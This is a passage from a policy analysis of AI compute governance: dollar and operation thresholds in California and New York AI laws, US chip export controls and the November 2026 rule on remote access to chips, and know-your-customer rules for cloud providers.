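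A dollar threshold works as intended if the law aims to regulate companies that can afford auditors and safety staff, but it is a poor way to catch dangerous models, because being cheap to train doesn't make a model safer. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi wrote of the amendment that required both conditions, "The AND, rather than an OR, makes my heart sink." According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the state agency could have changed the operation counts from 2027 but not the dollar amounts. If the agency had lowered the count to cover smaller models, those that cost less than $100 million would still have been exempt.

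Newsom's objection applied to any threshold based on size. He argued that a law aimed at the most expensive models could create false confidence, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He later signed SB 53, which has the same weakness.

New York's original definition was reasonably clear for a company renting H100s by the hour, but not for one training on chips that only one cloud company rents out. *RTFB*, a commentary on the RAISE Act, called the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope", and it was generous, since the developer did the assessing.

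SB 53 offers useful criteria for comparing the tests. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, when the department recommends changes to the thresholds, it must consider whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027.

Operation counts do fairly well on the first two. The developer can estimate the count before training starts, and the price of chips doesn't affect it. The Institute for Law & AI prefers them to tests based on the developer because it considers them clear, measurable and verifiable. But outsiders often can't verify them. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, with the legal threshold in the middle. Developers must also know which work to count, and New York's amended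 act includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A dollar test has most of the same problems, since an outsider who doesn't know how long a run took can't price it either, and it also requires choosing which price to use.

Revenue is the easiest of the three to check for companies that publish accounts, and a developer knows last year's figure before it starts training. But it measures sales, not the scale of AI work. A start-up that raised $2 billion and spent $500 million on one training run before selling anything would escape the heavier duties in both states. Either dollar test would have covered it. The California experts had warned that thresholds based on the developer "may inadvertently ignore key players", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Legislators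 adopted a revenue threshold anyway, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also uses $500 million in revenue.

Cost can also be one factor among several. Under the European Union's AI Act, the default threshold is 10^25 operations, but regulators may also consider a model's estimated training cost, energy use or number of users. A cost estimate that is wrong by a factor of two does less harm in that role, because the decision doesn't depend on any single figure.

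### Naming an official price

A legislature could remove the developer's choice of price by specifying which one to use. SB 1047 did something similar for inflation, adjusting its dollar amounts each year by a consumer price index that a state agency publishes. A state could publish a price per chip-hour every January, or adopt one of the rental indexes that analysts and exchanges already use. Every developer would then use the same price and know it before training began.

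An official rental price would work well for H100s, and averaging it over a year would reduce the effect of shortages but not remove it. In-house chips would need a conversion rule, because the main indexes follow Nvidia and AMD chips. Counting each TPU v7 as 2.3 H100s turns the 50 million chip-hours into 115 million H100-hours, which would cost about $315 million at October 2026's average neocloud rent of $2.74, though nobody would have paid that amount for the run. With a fixed conversion and an official price, the dollar test is in effect an operation threshold that changes with rental prices. Legislators who want the threshold to rise as compute gets cheaper could write a yearly increase into the law and leave prices out of it.

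The alternative is to count what developers spend. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July, defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for them. This avoids cloud prices, but owners and renters of chips would again report different costs. For the example run, Google would report less than Anthropic if it counted only the value the chips lost, but about $550 million if it counted their full purchase price. Regulators would need a rule for dividing hardware costs between training and other uses. But the definition covers all of a company's AI development, on which the largest developers spend billions of dollars a year, so errors of this size would matter much less than they do for a $100 million threshold on a single run.

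## What do export controls need prices for, and how do they treat rented chips?

US export controls avoid the problem with dollar thresholds because they measure chips by performance. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the single-chip limits on which they are still based. The measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak rate multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

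A data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for export to China. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also needs one if its performance is high for its size, which makes it harder to get around the limit by selling several small chips instead of one big one.

An exporter can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from its specifications, and the result doesn't change with the market. H100 rents rose sharply in early 2026, but the chip's TPP stayed the same. If the limit had been set in dollars, Nvidia could have made a banned chip legal to export by cutting its price.

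TPP ignores memory, though. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) partly corrects for this. Until January 2026, the Bureau presumed it would refuse licenses to sell advanced chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor). An H100 can qualify for this review, but a B200 can't.

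### Where prices still matter

Analysts need prices to judge how well export controls work, starting with estimating how many chips China has. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer listed in Shanghai, earns nearly all its revenue from accelerators. Its revenue and estimated shipments imply an average price of about $6,400 per chip in 2024 and $8,500 in 2025. An analyst who used the 2024 price to convert $1 billion of 2025 revenue into chips would count about 156,000 instead of 118,000, an overcount of about a third.

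The rise could reflect a better chip, stronger demand, or an error in the shipment estimate. If the estimate is 20% too low, the implied price is 25% too high. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, doesn't report revenue from its AI chips separately, so analysts can't make even this rough calculation from its accounts.

Outsiders also have to use revenue in place of chip counts when they check Nvidia's sales to China. One condition of the January policy, set out in the Federal Register, is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments of the same product to customers in the United States. Nvidia can count the units, but an outsider may know only the revenue. If the chip cost 20% more in China, Chinese revenue equal to half of American revenue would mean that China received only 42% as many chips.

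Smuggling estimates have a similar problem. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips involving a company called Megaspeed, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. That sum would buy about 245,000 to 273,000 GPUs in GB200 racks at $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, or 480,000 bare chips at $25,000 each. Anywhere from none to most of them could have reached China. A smuggled chip also has two prices, the one Nvidia received and the one the final buyer paid, so the number of chips in a seizure valued at $50 million depends on which price was used.

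### Foreign rent and Chinese chips

A Chinese developer who can't buy an H100 can rent one abroad or buy a domestic chip, and comparing the two shows how much a control on renting would cost the developer. Suppose a Cambricon chip costs $8,500 and the server adds 64%, the average that Cottier and colleagues used, for a total of about $13,900. With the assumptions from the earlier H100 example, the chip costs about 95 cents an hour.

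The Cambricon chip is cheaper than an H100 rented at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour only if it does at least 41% as much useful work. At the October 2025 price of $1.70, it would have to do 56% as much. The server multiplier is doubtful for cheap chips, and if the other equipment costs $10,000 per chip, the 41% threshold rises to 48%.

If the chip does only a quarter of an H100's work, the developer pays $3.81 for the equivalent of one H100-hour, 62% more than the foreign rent. That would raise the cost of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours from about $6.6 million to $10.6 million, a difference a well-funded developer could easily pay. A run of 50 million H100-hours would cost an extra $73 million, which is more serious but still small compared with what the largest developers spend.

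A control that only made compute 62% more expensive probably wouldn't stop a leading Chinese developer. Controls do more damage if the developer can't get enough chips at any price, or has to wait for them and rewrite its software. An average price per chip doesn't reflect these problems, and a low price for Cambricon's chips doesn't help a buyer who can't get them.

### How rented chips escaped the controls

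For years the controls covered selling a chip but not renting it out. In January 2009 the Bureau issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Bureau also did not count it as an export when a foreign customer used a program on an American server, as long as the customer couldn't download the program or receive its code.

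This left a large gap once the Bureau began to restrict AI chips. From November 2023, the Bureau required a license to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese developer's office in Singapore couldn't buy even one H100 without a license, but it could rent thousands from a nearby data center.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first large-scale attempt to deal with chip rental. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, days before leaving office. It would have required licenses worldwide, with rules that varied by country tier, and it added a control on the weights of certain closed AI models.

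According to JD Supra, one of its exceptions, for certain shipments to allied countries, required the buyer to promise not to transfer the chips outside those countries. This promise also covered selling access to the chips over the cloud. If a shipment exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the Bureau had to receive the promise before the chips left.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that industry and US allies had protested against it. The Diffusion Rule had moved part of the 2023 requirement to a different section of the regulations, according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, so it was unclear whether that older requirement still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements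 Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance the Bureau issued on May 31, 2026, confirming that it did. The guidance settled who could buy chips but still didn't prevent anyone from renting them.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control law to remote access. In August the Commerce Department was considering its own limits, according to Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, was reportedly seeking to rent Nvidia chips from European neoclouds in early November, when US law did not yet restrict such deals (Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

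### The rule in force since November 19

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now restricts large rentals by controlling shipments of the chips, without declaring that renting is an export. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country on the US arms embargo list, which includes China. This also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Wiley's alert concludes that this considerably narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it.

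"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. According to Morrison Foerster, that total can be reached at one data center or across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data center later begins to supply Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already doing so before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

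A separate provision now requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. The Bureau considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports.

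The rule took effect without prior public comment. The Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, which leaves it only 29 days to make changes before the deadline for existing services. The Bureau also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule's regulations. Operators may also have to worry about past business, because the rule includes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable".

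### What 12 million TPP buys

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to about 760 of them. Renting them for a year at March's contract price of $2.35 an hour would cost about $16 million, and buying them with their servers at $35,000 per chip would cost about $27 million.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 are enough. The GB200 has about 40,000, and the GB300, with its faster 4-bit arithmetic, has about 60,000. Four GB200 racks of 72 GPUs total 11.5 million TPP, just under the threshold, while three GB300 racks exceed it. At the $3.7 million to $4 million that Apple reportedly paid for each GB300 rack, three would cost $11 million to $12 million.

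The table converts the threshold into a year's rent at some of the prices discussed earlier.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Price per chip-hour | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | $2.35 (one-year contract) | $16 million |
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | $5.19 (AWS, reserved) | $35 million |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | $12.36 (AWS, reserved) | $36 million |
| TPU v7 | 36,900 | 325 | $1.60 (Anthropic's estimated rate) | $4.6 million |
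| TPU v7 | 36,900 | 325 | $5.40 (Google, three-year commitment) | $15 million |
| TPU v7 | 36,900 | 325 | $12.00 (Google, on demand) | $34 million |

If the Bureau had written the threshold in dollars, the amount of computing power it allowed would have depended heavily on the rental price. A limit of $16 million a year would permit 760 H100s at the contract rate, or about 1,140 TPU v7 chips at the rate Anthropic seems to pay. Together, those TPUs have 3.5 times as much computing power as the H100s.

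### Is it the right number?

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule as preventing access to enough computing power to train or run advanced models. Whether 12 million TPP is enough depends on the meaning of "advanced". DeepSeek trained V3, which was among the strongest open models when it came out, on 2,048 H800s with a total of about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the threshold. With 760 H800s, roughly the threshold, the same run would have been slow but possible, taking about five months instead of 57 days.

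At the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, 760 H100s would need about seven and a half years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the California and New York laws apply, and about nine months to perform 10^25, the EU's threshold. A company with one allotment just below the limit could therefore train a respectable model, but not a frontier model on the scale of recent American ones.

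A low threshold makes more sense if the aim is to restrict experiments and the running of finished models, because developers can split this work among several small groups of chips. A low threshold also leaves a margin for more efficient training methods. The argument for a higher threshold is that 760 H100s are a modest purchase for an ordinary company. If a Chinese bank or carmaker rents that many chips for customer service, its provider faces the same license requirement as if it had rented them to an AI developer, unless the work counts as a commercial recommender system.

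The Diffusion Rule's figure of 253 million TPP is 21 times the newer one. The two aren't directly comparable, since the older figure determined when a buyer in an allied country had to send its promise to the Bureau in advance. But the gap suggests that officials have no settled view of how much compute is worth monitoring. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how it adds up linked sites.

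### Splitting the work among providers

A Chinese developer could try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. The chips would total about 111 million TPP, more than nine times the threshold, but each provider would be below it. The total for a data center includes all its customers from the listed countries, so this works only if the providers don't already have many other customers from those countries.

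Chips spread across ten sites are far less useful for training one large model than 7,000 in one place, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and the connections between sites are slow. Separate sites are much better suited to running experiments, generating training data and serving users. If the developer joined the sites for a single training run, they might count as linked data centers. But the license requirement depends on what the supplier or operator knows, and a provider might not know that its customer was also using machines elsewhere.

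Chinese companies could also rent through intermediaries. The rule covers indirect access and requires data centers to check who owns their customers, so its effect depends partly on how well they do this.

Enforcement will be difficult because the threshold of 760 H100s is less than 0.002% of the world's roughly 44 million H100-equivalents. Satellite images can reveal a new data center, but not which customers are using three racks inside it.

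The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has to enforce a rule it didn't write. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS therefore had less control than usual over details it has to interpret, though that doesn't make the rule ineffective.

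A large, established provider has good reason to comply even if inspections are rare, because the license requirement applies to chips going into the data center, not only the ones Chinese customers use. An operator with 50,000 GPUs that rented 800 of them to a Chinese developer without a license would risk its supply of new chips for about $16 million a year in rent. A small company set up mainly to serve Chinese customers has much less incentive to comply. To address this, the Bureau says it will watch for host governments that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions and new license requirements.

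### What the rule costs sellers

Opponents of chip controls argue that American companies lose sales and that Chinese customers switch to Chinese chips. The immediate loss of sales from this rule is probably small, because a provider that turns away a Chinese customer during a shortage like the one in early 2026 can usually find another customer.

The rules burden operators in the five added countries more. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a license for advanced chips even if none of its customers are Chinese, while an American company building nearby only has to report. This favors American cloud companies in Southeast Asia, although they too need a license to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. Nvidia may lose some sales to local operators, but American operators could buy many of the same chips.

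The long-term argument is harder to assess. Chinese developers who can't rent Nvidia chips have more reason to adapt their software to domestic ones, and the revenue helps Cambricon and Huawei design better chips. The one-third rise in Cambricon's implied price is weak evidence of this shift, because it came before the rule and could have other causes. The rule also hinders the shift by leaving chip designers in the restricted countries with fewer ways to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

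### What happened to Chinese developers

The rule's clearest early effect is a canceled deal. Moonshot dropped a $150 million agreement to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data center in Indonesia the week the rule came out, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. An outsider who knows only the value of a deal like this needs a rental price and a contract length to tell whether it crosses the threshold. The table assumes B200s rent for either $12.36 an hour, AWS's reserved price, or $5.60, which is March's H100 contract price multiplied by the ratio of AWS's B200 price to its H100 price.

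| Contract length | At $5.60 per chip-hour | At $12.36 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3,060 chips, 110 million TPP | 1,390 chips, 50 million TPP |
| 3 years | 1,020 chips, 37 million TPP | 460 chips, 17 million TPP |
| 5 years | 610 chips, 22 million TPP | 280 chips, 10 million TPP |

The deal was above 12 million TPP in every case except the last, so it very likely needed a license. Because Indonesia is one of the five added countries, any chips that hadn't yet arrived would probably have needed one anyway. The cancellation therefore shows that the rule had an effect, but not that the threshold was the deciding factor.

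Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete cutoff, while the rule still allows rentals below the threshold and licenses above it. But a delay of this length would hurt Moonshot far more than a higher price per chip-hour, because its competitors would release several models in the meantime.

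If Chinese releases become less frequent in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown is due to the rule. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies are also acting against the distillation of their models, which could also slow releases.

Congress may also act. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act. A statute would last longer than the present rule, which the Commerce Department could withdraw as it did the Diffusion Rule.

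## Could know-your-customer rules for cloud providers fill the gap?

Every company that rents out accelerators knows which chips each customer used, for how many hours and at what price, because it has to send a bill. Outside analysts spend most of their effort estimating these same numbers. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require providers to verify their customers' identities and sometimes to report what those customers do, so they could in principle reveal the numbers. But their designers wanted to catch misuse, and hardly any version requires providers to report the price.

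### The banking model

When a company opens a bank account in the United States, the bank has to identify the company and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. The bank assesses each customer's risk and investigates riskier customers more closely. It then monitors the account and has to report suspicious activity, as well as cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, to FinCEN, a unit of the US Treasury.

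*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes identity checks by companies that sell computing power. A provider would collect the customer's company name, proof of incorporation, and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, check them against government registries, and ask in general terms what the computing is for. These checks would apply only to customers above a threshold of computing, measured in operations. Providers can estimate operations from the chip-hours they bill, the chip's peak rate and an assumed utilization.

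If the threshold were 10^25 operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, a customer renting 5,000 H100s at 25% utilization would cross it after about 93 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come on about day 46 and day 74. If the provider still hadn't completed its know-your-customer checks on day 93, it would have to cut off access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to come near the threshold, because most use far less compute and frontier developers use far more.

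The provider would keep the records and report only customers that match a high-risk profile, such as a company with strong ties to a country of concern or with money of unclear origin. The government would therefore not receive the records of a large American developer that raised no suspicion.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers could do with data they already hold, and gives them four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing rules by cutting off access. Record keeping matters most for cost estimates. For billing, providers already log the type of hardware and the hours used, which customers would find very hard to falsify. Names and addresses are easier to fake. Heim and colleagues also suggest that governments collect aggregated, anonymous statistics on compute use, which would help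 a cost estimator more than records on one suspicious customer.

### From cybercrime to chip exports

The first US effort targeted hackers who rented American servers and moved on before investigators could trace them. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI also called for cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

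The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one proposed rule. Providers would collect each foreign customer's name, address, beneficial owners, contact details, IP addresses and payment method, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. If a foreign customer trained a covered large model, the provider would have 15 days to report the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the type of accelerator.

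The rule has been proposed but not enacted, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could still finalize the identity checks without the reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats Biden's order as having imposed identity checks on providers, but the order only told the department to propose them.

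Customer checks returned in January 2026 as a condition for exporting H200-class chips to China. An exporter that wants case-by-case review must describe how the buyer checks its own customers and certify that those checks will keep out unauthorized remote users. It must also list the remote users based in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or with an ultimate parent company there. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about 100 extra license applications a year, so the records would cover few buyers. But the exporter must also state how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States, a figure Epoch AI has to estimate from Nvidia's revenue.

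The November 2026 rule makes customer checks necessary in practice. An operator has to find out the home country of each customer and its ultimate parent, then add up the computing power it supplies to all customers from the listed countries. For example, 400 H100s rented to a Chinese bank and 170 B200s rented to a Chinese carmaker total about 12.4 million TPP, which is above the limit of 12 million, although each customer alone is far below it. The operator also has to repeat the check, since a customer can rent more chips or get a new owner.

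Chip sellers will probably ask data centers for written statements about their customers, because the rule applies when the seller knows how the buyer will use the chips. Not asking is a poor defense because, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the Bureau's general guidance requires a seller to inquire when there is a warning sign, and a seller can't avoid responsibility by discouraging customers from discussing their plans. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the chips that serve customers from the listed countries separate from the rest.

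### Field by field

A cost estimator would want these records to show who used which chips, when, for how many hours, and at what price. The table also includes Avellar and Grunewald's proposal to audit the computing power that cloud companies supply.

| Proposal or rule | Identity | Chip type | Chip-hours | Dates | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Yes, with owners | Known to the provider | Yes, converted into operations | Not listed | No |
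| Proposed rule, January 2024 | Foreign customers only | For large training runs | No, only estimated operations | For large training runs | No, only the means of payment |
| License policy, January 2026 | Remote users tied to eight countries | Yes | No | No | Price of the chip, but no rent |
| License rule, November 2026 (implied) | Home country and ultimate parent | Yes, to calculate TPP | No | No | No |
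| Avellar and Grunewald's audits, 2026 | Yes | Yes, to calculate operations | Yes | Totals every six months | Possibly, in supporting bills |

The January 2026 policy gets a partial mark for price because the Bureau's standard license application includes the unit price. Officials can therefore see what a Chinese buyer pays for an H200, but not what that buyer charges its own cloud customers.

Small differences in what providers report would greatly affect the precision of cost estimates. Suppose that under the 2024 proposal a provider had reported a training run of 10^26 operations on H100s. An analyst would have to guess the utilization, and a range of 15% to 35% gives 79 million to 185 million chip-hours, or $160 million to $370 million at $2 an hour. The provider's invoice would list the exact hours. Under the proposal, the provider would have reported the customer's credit card or account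 number but not the amount it charged.

Avellar and Grunewald's audits come closest to what an estimator needs. Twice a year, cloud companies would report the total operations each customer used, backed by billing and usage records. The audits would help the Bureau enforce a limit on how much computing power foreign clouds may sell to certain customers. Avellar and Grunewald, writing before the November rule, consider the audits moderately effective and relatively invasive.

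Even a complete six-month total would mix final training runs with experiments and serving users. Software might be able to separate these by how the chips behave. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves, and real ones vary more. Heim and colleagues worry that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. For estimating an industry's average spending on training, a 5% error would be small compared with the other errors in the estimate.

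A price field would also need careful definition. In one example from the 2024 proposal, an American company buys shares in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for its own computing power. The foreign company has paid for compute with shares, so its cost depends on what those shares are worth. A useful record would have to include credits, prepayments and contract length as well as the hourly rate.

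### Training without a customer

The main limit of any know-your-customer rule is that it misses companies training on their own chips, because there is no customer to identify. Google, for example, can train a Gemini model on its own TPUs without a cloud account or bill.

Egan and Heim leave open whether the rules should cover in-house use. They think covering it would probably require a new executive order, because the 2021 order covers only cloud services. Heim and colleagues say a large company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. The 2024 proposal defined a customer as someone who contracts with a provider, which excludes in-house runs. It also exempted accounts whose customers and beneficial owners are all American, so most American developers renting chips would have been exempt too. The government's reports would probably have missed GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini Ultra.

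Extending know-your-customer rules to cloud providers' own use of their chips would reveal chip-hours but not a meaningful price, because customer records don't include what providers pay for the chips. Google's customer records, for example, don't include what it pays Broadcom for a TPU.

### Objections

Privacy is the most common objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider KYC for cloud providers incompatible with privacy regulation, and cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Heim and colleagues reply that only a few companies train frontier models, and that privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals. Providers can also count chip-hours without looking at a customer's code or data. These points answer the objection well for billing records but less well for beneficial owners,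 whose dates of birth and home addresses are on Egan and Heim's list. A cost estimator needs none of that information, but removing names wouldn't hide the largest customers, since an anonymous record of 100,000 chips could belong to only a few companies.

Compliance could be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion to prevent financial crime in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its 2024 proposal would take each provider an average of 274 hours to set up, about seven weeks of one person's work, and 91 hours a year after that. That is trivial for Amazon but not for a small web host. The proposal covered foreign customers of every size, including those on free trials, while Egan and Heim's threshold would exempt nearly all of these customers. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies,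 objected that the proposal's scope was incoherent and its standards for a "risk-based" program were too vague.

Foreign customers might also move to providers outside the United States, as companies warned the Commerce Department in 2021. Egan and Heim accept that the United States could push away customers who value privacy if it acts alone, and want it to agree on common rules with its allies. American officials have some influence over foreign clouds because those clouds depend on American chips, and the November 2026 rule uses this influence. But a customer who moved to a provider outside the system would still disappear from the price data. If the customers who left had the lowest contract prices, the average of the remaining prices would be too high.

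Resellers make it harder to tell who is using the chips. Under the 2024 proposal, American providers would have had to make sure their foreign resellers checked customers too, and to drop any reseller that didn't fix known problems within 30 days. The i2Coalition argued that this ignored how little access providers have to information about resellers' customers. Resale can also cause double counting in cost data. If a neocloud rents 10 million chip-hours to a hyperscaler, which rents them to an AI developer, adding up the neocloud's and hyperscaler's reports gives 20 million. The reports would need to separate sales to resellers from sales to final users.

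*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer could split its work among several providers to stay below a threshold. Bank customers did the same to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Congress made the practice, known as structuring, a crime. A large training run is harder to divide than a cash deposit. Heim and colleagues would have providers report the rate of computing as well as the total, so that regulators could notice a developer who trained one model in stages at different companies. Splitting complicates cost estimates even when nobody is hiding anything. Anthropic uses chips at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so an analyst would have to add up all three providers' records to get its total.

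Detecting work split across providers requires them to compare customer lists, which may conflict with competition law. Egan and Heim note that US antitrust agencies have said sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they recommend similar guidance for KYC. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

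Neither answer would make it safe for rivals to share prices. If a few large sellers knew each other's current contract rates, each could more easily avoid undercutting the others. Some of this risk remains if a government agency collects the data and publishes too much detail. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete makers actually charged, and within a year average prices had risen by 15% to 20%. Publishing old data or broad averages is much safer.

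### Other ways to collect the data

A statistics agency could survey cloud companies in confidence. Companies would have more reason to answer it honestly than to answer an enforcement agency like the Bureau of Industry and Security honestly, because US law restricts the use of confidential survey data to statistics. The agency could ask each provider for its chip-hours and revenue by chip type and contract length, and publish an average contract price every quarter. This would improve on the private rental indexes, which depend on voluntary answers or a sample of deals.

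Publishing an average rent for each chip would work well for the H100, which dozens of companies rent out, but not for the TPU. Statistical agencies normally withhold a figure that would reveal one company's data, and an average TPU rent would be based almost entirely on Google's prices. An agency could combine all chips into one average price per H100-equivalent hour, but that would hide the difference between TPUs and GPUs. Alternatively, it could let approved researchers study the individual records under an oath of secrecy.

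The US Bureau of Labor Statistics already compiles a producer price index for data processing and hosting from a voluntary survey of companies. It measures changes in price, not price levels, so a rise from 100 to 110 could mean that rents went from $2.00 to $2.20 or from $10 to $11. It also covers ordinary hosting along with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that the large cloud companies don't report AI revenue separately and that conventional services probably still bring in most of their cloud revenue. If accelerators made up a fifth of the index and their rents rose 38%, as one-year H100 contracts did in early 2026, that alone would raise the whole index by less than 8%. A separate index for accelerator rentals would be more useful, but it would still need a starting price in dollars.

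Export filings are another source the government already has. Avellar and Grunewald note that exporters file shipment details electronically, where the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Industry and Security can see them but the public can't. The filings include a dollar value, so the Census Bureau could publish average values for broad classes of accelerators. But a shipment from Google to its own data center abroad isn't a sale, so its declared value would be a poor guide to the market price.

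Lawmakers could instead require data center operators to report, which would also cover in-house use. The EU already requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 400 TPUs, to report their energy use, installed power and data traffic, whether or not they have outside customers. The form doesn't cover accelerators, but regulators could add fields for the number and type of chips.

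A simpler rule would require developers to disclose the type of chip and the number of chip-hours used to train each frontier model. Large developers already publish reports on their models under California's SB 53, so legislators could add this to that requirement. For models trained on Nvidia chips, it would remove most of the uncertainty about cost. Epoch AI's inputs for GPT-4.5 give a cost anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion. If OpenAI disclosed, say, 200 million H100-hours, the same range of hourly prices would give $300 million to $600 million.

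Disclosure would help less with in-house chips, because analysts would still disagree about what Google pays for a TPU. Developers would object that rivals could learn how they train their models, but publishing the reports a year late would make the information less useful to competitors and do little harm to cost research. Regulators could check a developer's figure for rented chips against its cloud provider's bills, but for Google's own TPUs they would have to rely on Google's logs.
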